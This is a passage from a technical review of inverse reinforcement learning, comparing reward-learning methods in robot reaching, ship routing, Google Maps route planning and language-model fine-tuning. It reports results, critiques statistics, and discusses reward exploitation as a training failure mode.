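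The reported spreads also weaken the comparison, because they suggest that one failed run accounts for most of each method's deficit. The paper labels them standard errors, but three non-negative results that average 0.36 can't have a standard error of 0.62, so they are probably standard deviations. If they are standard deviations across the three runs, two of the exact maximum entropy runs ended almost on the goal and one ended about 1.1 away, while two AIRL runs ended within about 0.2 of the goal and one about 1.4 away.

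More training closed most of the gap for AIRL. The new policies in the table were trained for 5 million steps, or a million attempts at a five-step task. After 15 million steps, the policy trained on AIRL's reward came within 0.08 of the goal. All four demonstrations end in the centre, so AIRL's X-shaped reward is high there, and an agent that explores for long enough finds the centre. Much of AIRL's poor score therefore came from slow learning. A small error remained because AIRL's reward peaked 0.04 from the centre, compared with 0.02 for BC-IRL's.

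A harder version of the task added an obstacle and provided 100 demonstrations from one corner. From unseen starts, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward ended 0.79 ± 0.65 from the goal and those trained on exact maximum entropy's reward ended 0.83 ± 0.01 away, which is no real difference. BC-IRL's reward was unreliable even from the original starts. New policies trained on it ended 0.62 away on average, although the policy trained alongside it had reached 0.08. A simple hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal worked better.

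### Reaching for new targets

The main experiment used a simulated Fetch robot, whose seven-jointed arm had 20 steps to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. During reward learning, the targets lay in a cube 0.2 metres wide. Szot and colleagues enlarged the cube for the tests. They call these tests new start distributions, although the change is in where the target is placed.

| What the learner transfers | 0.25 m cube | 0.4 m cube | 0.55 m cube |
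|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward, new policy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward, new policy | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| GAIL policy | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Behavioural cloning policy | 86% | 56% | 35% |

The largest cube has 21 times the volume of the original, so fewer than 5% of its targets lie inside the original cube. AIRL's reward transferred well to the middle cube, where it beat every transferred policy, and failed only in the largest. A shortage of demonstrations doesn't explain this failure. With five demonstrations instead of 100, AIRL's reward gave 42% in the largest cube and BC-IRL's gave 69%.

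Policy training also affected the scores. In a test with only targets just outside the original cube, AIRL's old policy succeeded 74% of the time. Further training on AIRL's own reward cut that to 5%. A policy trained from scratch on the same reward reached nearly 100%, so the reward alone can't explain the low score after further training.

A second robot task, with three fingers and one demonstration, provides less evidence about generalisation. BC-IRL's reward brought the fingertips closer to their targets than AIRL's did, but its lead was similar in the original setting, and neither method got worse as the starting positions spread out. All these tasks consist of reaching for a point, which suits a bowl-shaped reward, so they don't show whether BC-IRL would learn a good reward for merging into traffic, where the best position depends on the other cars.

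### Correct rewards and easy ones

AIRL's improvement with longer training illustrates the difference between a correct reward and a well-shaped one. A reward is correct for a task if the policy that maximises it also maximises the true reward, and well shaped if an untrained agent can find that policy quickly.

Suppose a goal lies 100 steps along a corridor, and only arriving earns a reward. This reward is correct, but an agent that moves at random rarely receives it. Potential shaping with a potential of minus the distance to the goal adds a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal, without changing the optimal policy. The ideal potential is each state's value under the optimal policy. With that potential, an agent in a deterministic world only has to choose the action with the highest immediate reward.

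Ng and Russell asked in 2000 whether IRL could be made to recover rewards that are easy to learn from. Objectives that compare the demonstrator's total reward with the learner's cannot favour the easier of two rewards that differ only by shaping, because shaping changes both totals equally. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats finding a correct reward and shaping it as separate problems.

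Sapora and colleagues found that policies retrained on rewards from a GAIL-style method did badly even in the original environment. Older IRL algorithms trained a policy to completion in every round, which tested whether the reward could train a good policy. GAIL-style methods skip this test because they update one policy gradually. Sapora and colleagues therefore made three changes, which they call IRL++. They train the discriminator on trajectories from all earlier policies, average five discriminators trained with five separate policies, and occasionally restart a policy from scratch.

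On the ant, these changes raised the correlation between the learned and true rewards from −0.02 to 0.67, measured in states the learner visited. Restarts mattered most, as the correlation was only 0.25 without them. Combining restarts with five discriminators, without the other changes, gave 0.63.

EvIL then keeps the IRL++ reward fixed and searches for a potential that makes it easier to learn from:

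1. Make 64 slightly altered copies of the current potential network.
2. For each copy, train a new policy from scratch on the reward plus the shaping.
3. Score the copy by the area under the policy's learning curve, which is larger if the policy improves early.
4. Move the potential towards the copies that scored well, and repeat for 300 generations.

The score uses the learned reward because the true reward is unknown. Shaping adds nothing to the total reward over an episode, so a copy can't score well simply by assigning larger rewards.

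In the original environments, policies trained on EvIL's shaped reward matched or beat the demonstrator on the hopper and the humanoid. Sapora and colleagues also tried using the demonstrator's value estimates as the potential. This helped training on the ant but hindered it on the hopper, walker and humanoid. They suspect that these estimates are accurate only in states a skilled policy visits, while an untrained policy needs guidance in other states.

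EvIL also did better than unshaped IRL++, and IRL++ better than behavioural cloning, when 5% of actions became random or the robot's limbs changed length. These tests changed the dynamics, not the starting points or goals, so they support using shaping in retraining but don't directly test the claim of overfitting. The search also takes a lot of computation, at 19,200 partial training runs. Sapora and colleagues recommend it only where a simulator that takes little compute can replace practice in the real world. If the reward is incorrect, shaping only helps the agent reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

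Exact planning can separate the two faults, because a planner that computes the best policy directly doesn't depend on the reward's shape. Tran and colleagues planned exactly in their recommender test, and IQ-Learn's rewards still did worse the more time the new policies spent in states a user had never visited. Rewards from another method, GenPQR, got worse at almost the same rate. Both methods' rewards were therefore wrong in unfamiliar states, not just hard to learn from.

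### Ships bound for new destinations

Longer training can also expose an incorrect reward. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) studied 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells and described each with 20 features, including ice, waves, and the distance and direction to the destination. They froze each learned reward, trained a new PPO policy on it, and counted how often the policy reached the destinations of held-out voyages.

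| Source of the reward | Average log-probability of held-out actions | New policy reaches the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid moves | −1.90 | 9% |
| Maximum causal entropy, linear | −1.76 | 18% |
| Simplified AIRL | −1.49 | 59% |
| Simplified PEMIRL | −1.62 | 59% |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −1.43 | 81% |
| GAIL discriminator | −1.38 | 62% |
| PEMIRL, original code | −1.29 | 35% |

With the linear reward, success rose to 38.5% during training and then fell to 17.5%. The policy had learned to loiter in high-reward cells, because arriving would end the voyage and stop the reward. More training made the policy worse because the best behaviour under this reward was wrong, whereas it helped in the point-mass task because the best behaviour under AIRL's reward was nearly right.

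The state-only version of AIRL did best, which shows that an adversarial reward can transfer to new destinations when the features describe those destinations. The simplified versions use the discriminator's raw output as the reward and leave out the policy's action probabilities. This makes them similar to GAIL, and their results are close to its 62%. GAIL's score is surprisingly good, since its discriminator should become uninformative when imitation succeeds. Perhaps the discriminator could still distinguish the ships from the learner when training stopped.

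How well a method predicted actions was a poor guide to how well it transferred. The original PEMIRL code predicted ships' moves best of the methods in the table, but its transfer score varied by 24 percentage points between runs. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used a planner to generate routes from the rewards, the linear reward produced the most realistic routes, while the simplified AIRL and PEMIRL rewards gave routes at least 12 times too long. Reaching the destination is a lenient test, since a ship could get there by an unrealistic route. The study used only three runs per method and one map.

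### Building progress into the reward

Some recent methods aim directly for a reward that rises as the task advances. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, train a reward network by ordinary regression on successful and failed attempts. A state at step $t$ of a $T$-step success gets the target $w(t)$, and a state in a failure gets $-w(t)$, where

$$w(t)=1-(1-p_t)^t,\qquad p_t=\frac{1-e^{\alpha t}}{1-e^{\alpha T}}$$

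Here $p_t$ is the assumed chance of entering the goal, or a dead end, at step $t$. The weight starts at 0 and reaches 1 at the end, and $\alpha$ controls how late it rises. The reward therefore climbs towards the goal and falls towards dead ends, such as an object pushed off a table. The learner gathers failed attempts as it practises, but it needs them labelled as failures. For tasks without a clear ending, Li and colleagues label attempts using a threshold on the true return, which an IRL algorithm normally doesn't have.

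*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) draws a related distinction between IRL, which explains demonstrated behaviour, and visual models, which use camera images to score how far a robot has advanced in a task. A progress score can credit a robot that succeeds in a way the demonstrator never used.

### Planning with the reward, and learning from cameras

A learner can also use the reward to plan while it acts. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) uses a planner that compares possible action sequences with a learned reward and value function. The planner learned a simulated navigation task from four demonstrations that began in a one-metre square. When the starting area grew to 40 by 40 metres, it handled significantly more starting positions than GAIL's policy. The comparison doesn't include a new policy trained on the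 same reward, so it doesn't show whether planning works better than retraining.

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to real robot arms with cameras. Its method, MPAIL2, uses demonstrations that don't record actions. It learns a compact description of the images, a model of how that description changes, and a reward for each change. In under 40 minutes it learned to pick up and place an object with 82% success, compared with 12% for behavioural cloning.

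Han and colleagues then reversed the direction of the task and continued training from the old networks. The best saved version placed the object correctly 94% of the time, compared with 53% for training from scratch. For pushing a block, the success rates were 90% and 88%. But they chose those versions afterwards by their success rates. At the end of training, continuing from the old networks was slightly ahead of training from scratch at placing, with 47% against 43%, and behind at pushing, with 64% against 80%. Besides the reward, the robot kept its image encoder, dynamics model, value function and policy, so the gain at placing can't be credited to the reward alone.

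## Route planning and language models, since 2023

Most of the experiments so far used small worlds or a few hundred demonstrations. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) applied IRL to a road network with about 200 million states, using 110 million recorded trips for training and 10 million for testing. Researchers can also apply IRL at large scale to language models by treating each word a model writes as an action.

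### The world's roads as one decision process

As in the taxi study of 2008, the states are road segments, the actions are turns and the dynamics are deterministic. Each destination creates a slightly different problem, because the trip ends there. With a learned reward, the planner can keep the same reward for every turn and change only the destination. A table of policies would need separate entries for each destination, 200 million times as many as for one. Google can also compute all the rewards in advance and answer each request with a fast graph search.

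Training is much harder. Barnes and colleagues divided the map into regions with separate reward models. They also merged road segments that lead to only one other segment and split up the busiest junctions. The merging and splitting made training 2.7 times as fast and barely affected the routes.

Maximum entropy IRL can also fail on a network with loops, because it adds up the weights of infinitely many routes and the sum may be infinite. Suppose every segment has three exits and a reward of −1. Adding a segment triples the number of routes but multiplies each route's weight by only $e^{-1}=0.37$. The total weight grows by a factor of 1.10 with each added segment, so the sum is infinite. With a reward of −1.2, the factor is 0.90 and the sum is finite. Barnes and colleagues proved a general condition for the sum to be finite, and saw training become unstable when rewards came close to zero.

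Their own method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), avoids the problem by modelling random choices for only $H$ steps:

1. Find the best route to the destination from every segment under the current reward, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finder.
2. Starting from the values of those routes, apply the maximum entropy recursion $H$ times.
3. From each segment of a recorded trip, follow the resulting random policy for $H$ steps and then take the best route.
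4. Compare these routes with ones that begin with the driver's actual turn, and adjust the reward to make that turn more likely.

Three earlier methods are special cases of this one. With $H=0$, it uses only the best route and is equivalent to maximum margin planning if the reward includes the margin. With $H=1$, the driver makes one softmax choice and then acts optimally, as in Bayesian IRL. With no limit on $H$, the method is maximum entropy IRL. Training with a horizon of $H=10$ gave the most accurate routes and was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people compare nearby alternatives carefully and only approximate the rest of the journey.

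### Matched routes

The main test measured how often the planner's route exactly matched the driver's. The table gives results for nine metropolitan areas. The simple reward is a weighted sum of road features, while the detailed one combines a neural network with a separate adjustable number for every road segment.

| Method | Driving, simple reward | Driving, detailed reward | Two-wheelers, simple reward | Two-wheelers, detailed reward |
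|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | – | 45.1% | – |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% | – | 44.8% | – |
| Maximum margin planning (LEARCH version) | 42.4% | 46.8% | 46.9% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian IRL, most probable reward | 45.2% | 49.9% | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% | 55.6% |

The reward model mattered far more than the choice among the last three algorithms. For RHIP, the detailed reward added 4.8 percentage points in driving, while RHIP beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.23 points. Barnes and colleagues call this lead and a smaller one for two-wheelers statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

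Worldwide, RHIP matched 49.6% of driving trips, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route with penalties, a relative gain of 15.9%. The paper also describes a 24.1% gain for two-wheelers as global, but worldwide two-wheeler data were unavailable, so that figure must come from the nine areas.

All these figures come from offline tests on trips from dates outside the training set. The trips were recorded from people using navigation, so the existing system's suggestions had probably influenced their routes, which would tend to favour the baseline. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) mentions improvements in live A/B experiments, which give some users the new system and others the old one, but reports no figures for them.

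The reward transferred to new trips and destinations on the same roads, but regional models lost accuracy when Barnes and colleagues tested them in other regions. The values learned for individual road segments can't transfer at all. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. The model learned a large positive adjustment that cancelled the penalty for private roads, which corrects the map error but reveals no preference that would apply elsewhere.

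The study did not measure reward exploitation, in which a policy scores well on the learned reward without doing what people want. But a planner that exploited errors in the learned reward would often have failed to match the held-out trips, so the match rate is an indirect check.

### Writing text as a series of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a decision process without a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics add that token to the text. The process starts with a user's prompt and ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit.

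Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give high probability to each next token in a set of good answers. This is behavioural cloning.

Some of the usual difficulties of IRL disappear when the task is writing text. The dynamics are known exactly and are deterministic, so the 2008 maximum entropy model and its causal successor agree. Resetting the learner to a demonstrated state only requires copying part of an answer.

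The main argument for learning a reward, that it can transfer to new dynamics, is weaker for language models. Adding a token has the same effect everywhere, so there are no new dynamics. A learned reward is useful only if it works for new prompts, new kinds of task or new models.

Demonstrations still leave part of the reward undetermined. Under the maximum entropy model without discounting, unlimited demonstrations determine the difference in total reward between two answers to the same prompt, but not between answers to different prompts. They also don't determine how an answer's total reward is divided among its tokens.

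AIRL's state-only reward does not remove the ambiguity here, because each new state contains the token just added, so a reward for states can express any preference between tokens. The linking condition in AIRL's theorem also fails, because each partial text can directly follow only one shorter text. This ambiguity matters little while the dynamics stay fixed. The practical difficulty is that datasets contain only a few answers to each prompt, so the reward for almost every other answer depends on how a neural network generalises.

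### IRL compared with fine-tuning

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) compared GAIL and an offline version of IQ-Learn with ordinary fine-tuning. The weight $\lambda$ on IQ-Learn's penalty controls how far the method departs from fine-tuning, and setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

The experiments used two Google language models, T5 in three sizes of up to 3 billion parameters and a version of PaLM 2. The tasks were summarising news articles and online posts, solving school maths problems, and translating English into German. IQ-Learn improved quality slightly, most clearly in maths. In translation, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 32.3 to 34.6 on test data with $\lambda$ set to the value that worked best on separate data.

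Diversity improved more than quality. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured diversity by how much a model's answers overlapped with one another, but did not test whether people found the more varied answers useful. Fine-tuning with an added bonus for randomness could also increase diversity, but it often reduced quality sharply.

IQ-Learn also worked better with small datasets. On the smallest subsets of the news data, fine-tuned models got worse with further training, while IQ-Learn's did not. Each IQ-Learn update took between 4% and 44% longer, depending on the size of the T5 model. Generating text from the model during training took much more computation. It increased diversity further but improved maths scores only slightly.

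A small experiment suggests that online training helps more when the agent can recover from mistakes, which may explain why it added so little for language models. In a simulated world where the agent could recover from a wrong turn, online IQ-Learn succeeded over 11% more often than the offline version. When recovery was impossible, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error. A language model can write a correction, but in the usual set-up it can't delete a wrong token and return to the earlier state.

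GAIL had the termination bias that Kostrikov and colleagues had found in robots. With positive rewards, the model often wrote summaries of the maximum length, and their quality fell. Adding the fine-tuning objective reduced this exploitation of the reward, but GAIL remained very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the learned reward and answer quality. For the online version of IQ-Learn, it was up to 0.65 for summaries of online posts, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for maths. Rewards derived from a fine-tuned model had correlations close to zero. Ranking answers is a weaker test than training a new policy on the reward, because training can produce high-scoring answers that no test set contains. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not train new models on the rewards, so the evidence for IQ-Learn concerns imitation.

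### Demonstrations that contain only answers

A different problem arises in fine-tuning when an expert's answer doesn't show how the expert reached it. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and countless sequences of steps could lead to the same answer. Calculating the answer's total probability would mean adding up the probabilities of reaching it through each sequence.

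*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids that sum by rewarding the final answer. Its method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and answers a question, and the critic tries to identify the expert's answer from a pair. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks the policy's answer instead.

The first version, in which the critic judged one answer at a time, was unstable. Once the policy matches the expert, such a critic can do no better than chance, so equally good answers receive different rewards at random. In the final version, the critic compares the expert's answer with the policy's and can declare a tie, which gives both the policy and the critic a partial reward. The critic also trains on answers from earlier rounds so that it doesn't forget old mistakes.

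RARO beat the best methods that don't use an answer checker by 13.7 percentage points on Countdown, a number puzzle, and by 8.2 points on a broad set of maths problems. On Countdown it nearly matched reinforcement learning with a checker. In poetry, with GPT-5 as the judge, its win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher than the baselines'.

The maths and puzzle gains can't come merely from exploiting flaws in the critic, because the researchers could check those answers. The poetry result is less certain, since GPT-5 may share some of the critic's preferences. All these scores measure the policy trained alongside the critic, so they don't show whether the reward could train a new policy.

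### Reusing a reward for reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier to score reasoning token by token. A classifier trained only to distinguish the expert from the learner could rely on writing style, so the positive examples also include the learner's attempts that reach the expert's final answer. The negative examples include attempts that don't reach that answer and expert reasoning with inserted errors.

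The experiments tested three models on school maths (GSM8K), broad multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). Each pair below gives accuracy after fine-tuning, then after R-AIRL.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 70.1% / 85.8% | 48.1% / 50.6% | 65.4% / 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 66.6% / 80.6% | 47.2% / 43.3% | 79.5% / 77.6% |
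| Qwen3, 4 billion | 76.6% / 90.4% | 53.9% / 55.6% | 67.4% / 69.2% |

R-AIRL won in seven of the nine comparisons, but only the GSM8K gains were large. The other four gains were between 1.7 and 2.5 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. The table uses the best of three versions of R-AIRL for each comparison. The versions differed in how often they scored the reasoning. Scoring every token was often unstable, and on GSM8K it left Qwen2.5 with an accuracy of only 38.4%.

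Fanconi and colleagues say that R-AIRL needs no external checker, but when a question has one correct answer, comparing the learner's answer with the expert's amounts to checking it. Some of R-AIRL's advantage over fine-tuning may therefore come from practising with feedback on the final answer rather than from its learned judgement of reasoning.

They also used the reward to choose one of 16 answers that a model wrote to each question. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. Rewards trained with Llama and Qwen3 on each of the three datasets also improved the choice among answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model. The improvement was up to 13 points and appeared in all 18 combinations, including those where the reward came from a different dataset.

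This is the clearest evidence in these language studies that a learned reward can work for another task and another model. But choosing among 16 ordinary answers gives little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. Training a new model on the reward would be a much harder test.

Fanconi and colleagues looked for signs of the learned reward being exploited during training. In some runs on MMLU-Pro, the reward kept rising without a lasting improvement in accuracy, especially when the method scored tokens more often. They could detect this because they had correct answers to check against. Open-ended writing has no such answers, so people would have to judge the results some other way.

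In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write candidate reward functions as code and improve them by evolutionary search on expert trajectories. They report that the rewards trained strong policies for simulated robots, grid-based tasks and Android phones. A person can read the code and look for loopholes before training a policy on it, which is difficult with a neural reward.

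### Inferring what a model was trained to do

IRL can also treat a trained language model as the demonstrator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on that reward. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes this reward's opacity as a safety problem and suggests using IRL to investigate the reward.

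*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tests IRL directly, using toxic comments. The researchers train a reward model on labelled comments, fine-tune language models on it with RLHF, and apply IRL to the fine-tuned models. Since they know the original reward, they can compare it with the recovered one. They want to find out which properties of the original survive, not to train another model on the recovered reward.

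The model's behaviour before RLHF matters for such an inference. RLHF usually penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the answer's reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward difference between two answers is therefore $\beta$ times the difference in how much their log-probabilities changed.

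If training raises a polite reply's probability from 10% to 40% and leaves a bland reply's at 30%, the polite reply's reward is higher by $\beta\log4=1.39\beta$. Comparing only the final probabilities would give a difference of just $0.29\beta$, because it would wrongly attribute the bland reply's higher probability under the reference model to the reward. Even with both models, the calculation is only approximate if training stopped early, and it can't compare rewards across prompts.

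### The case for plain fine-tuning

Someone who only wants a model that answers like the demonstrators has good reasons to use supervised fine-tuning. When the dynamics are fixed, a reward loses its main advantage over a policy. Training the model on its own outputs also helps less when it can't undo its mistakes. Under certain conditions, Foster and colleagues' error bound for behavioural cloning grows only linearly with task length, so compounding errors need not be severe. Fine-tuning takes less compute and is more stable, and there is no learned reward for the model to exploit.

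The experimental gains from IRL don't clearly overturn this argument. Wulfmeier and colleagues found mostly small improvements in quality, and fine-tuning beat R-AIRL in two of nine comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar also cite two studies from 2025 in which even spurious or minimal rewards improved mathematical reasoning. Those gains may come from the model learning a better answer format, which it could also learn from good demonstrations. A higher score after training on a learned reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward captured the expert's reasoning.

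The argument is weaker when demonstrations are few or omit the reasoning. Cai and colleagues found that RARO beat fine-tuning both on the bare answers and on answers supplemented with the model's own reasoning. Fine-tuning also provides no separate score for choosing among several answers, and the scores that Wulfmeier and colleagues derived from fine-tuned models were almost unrelated to quality.
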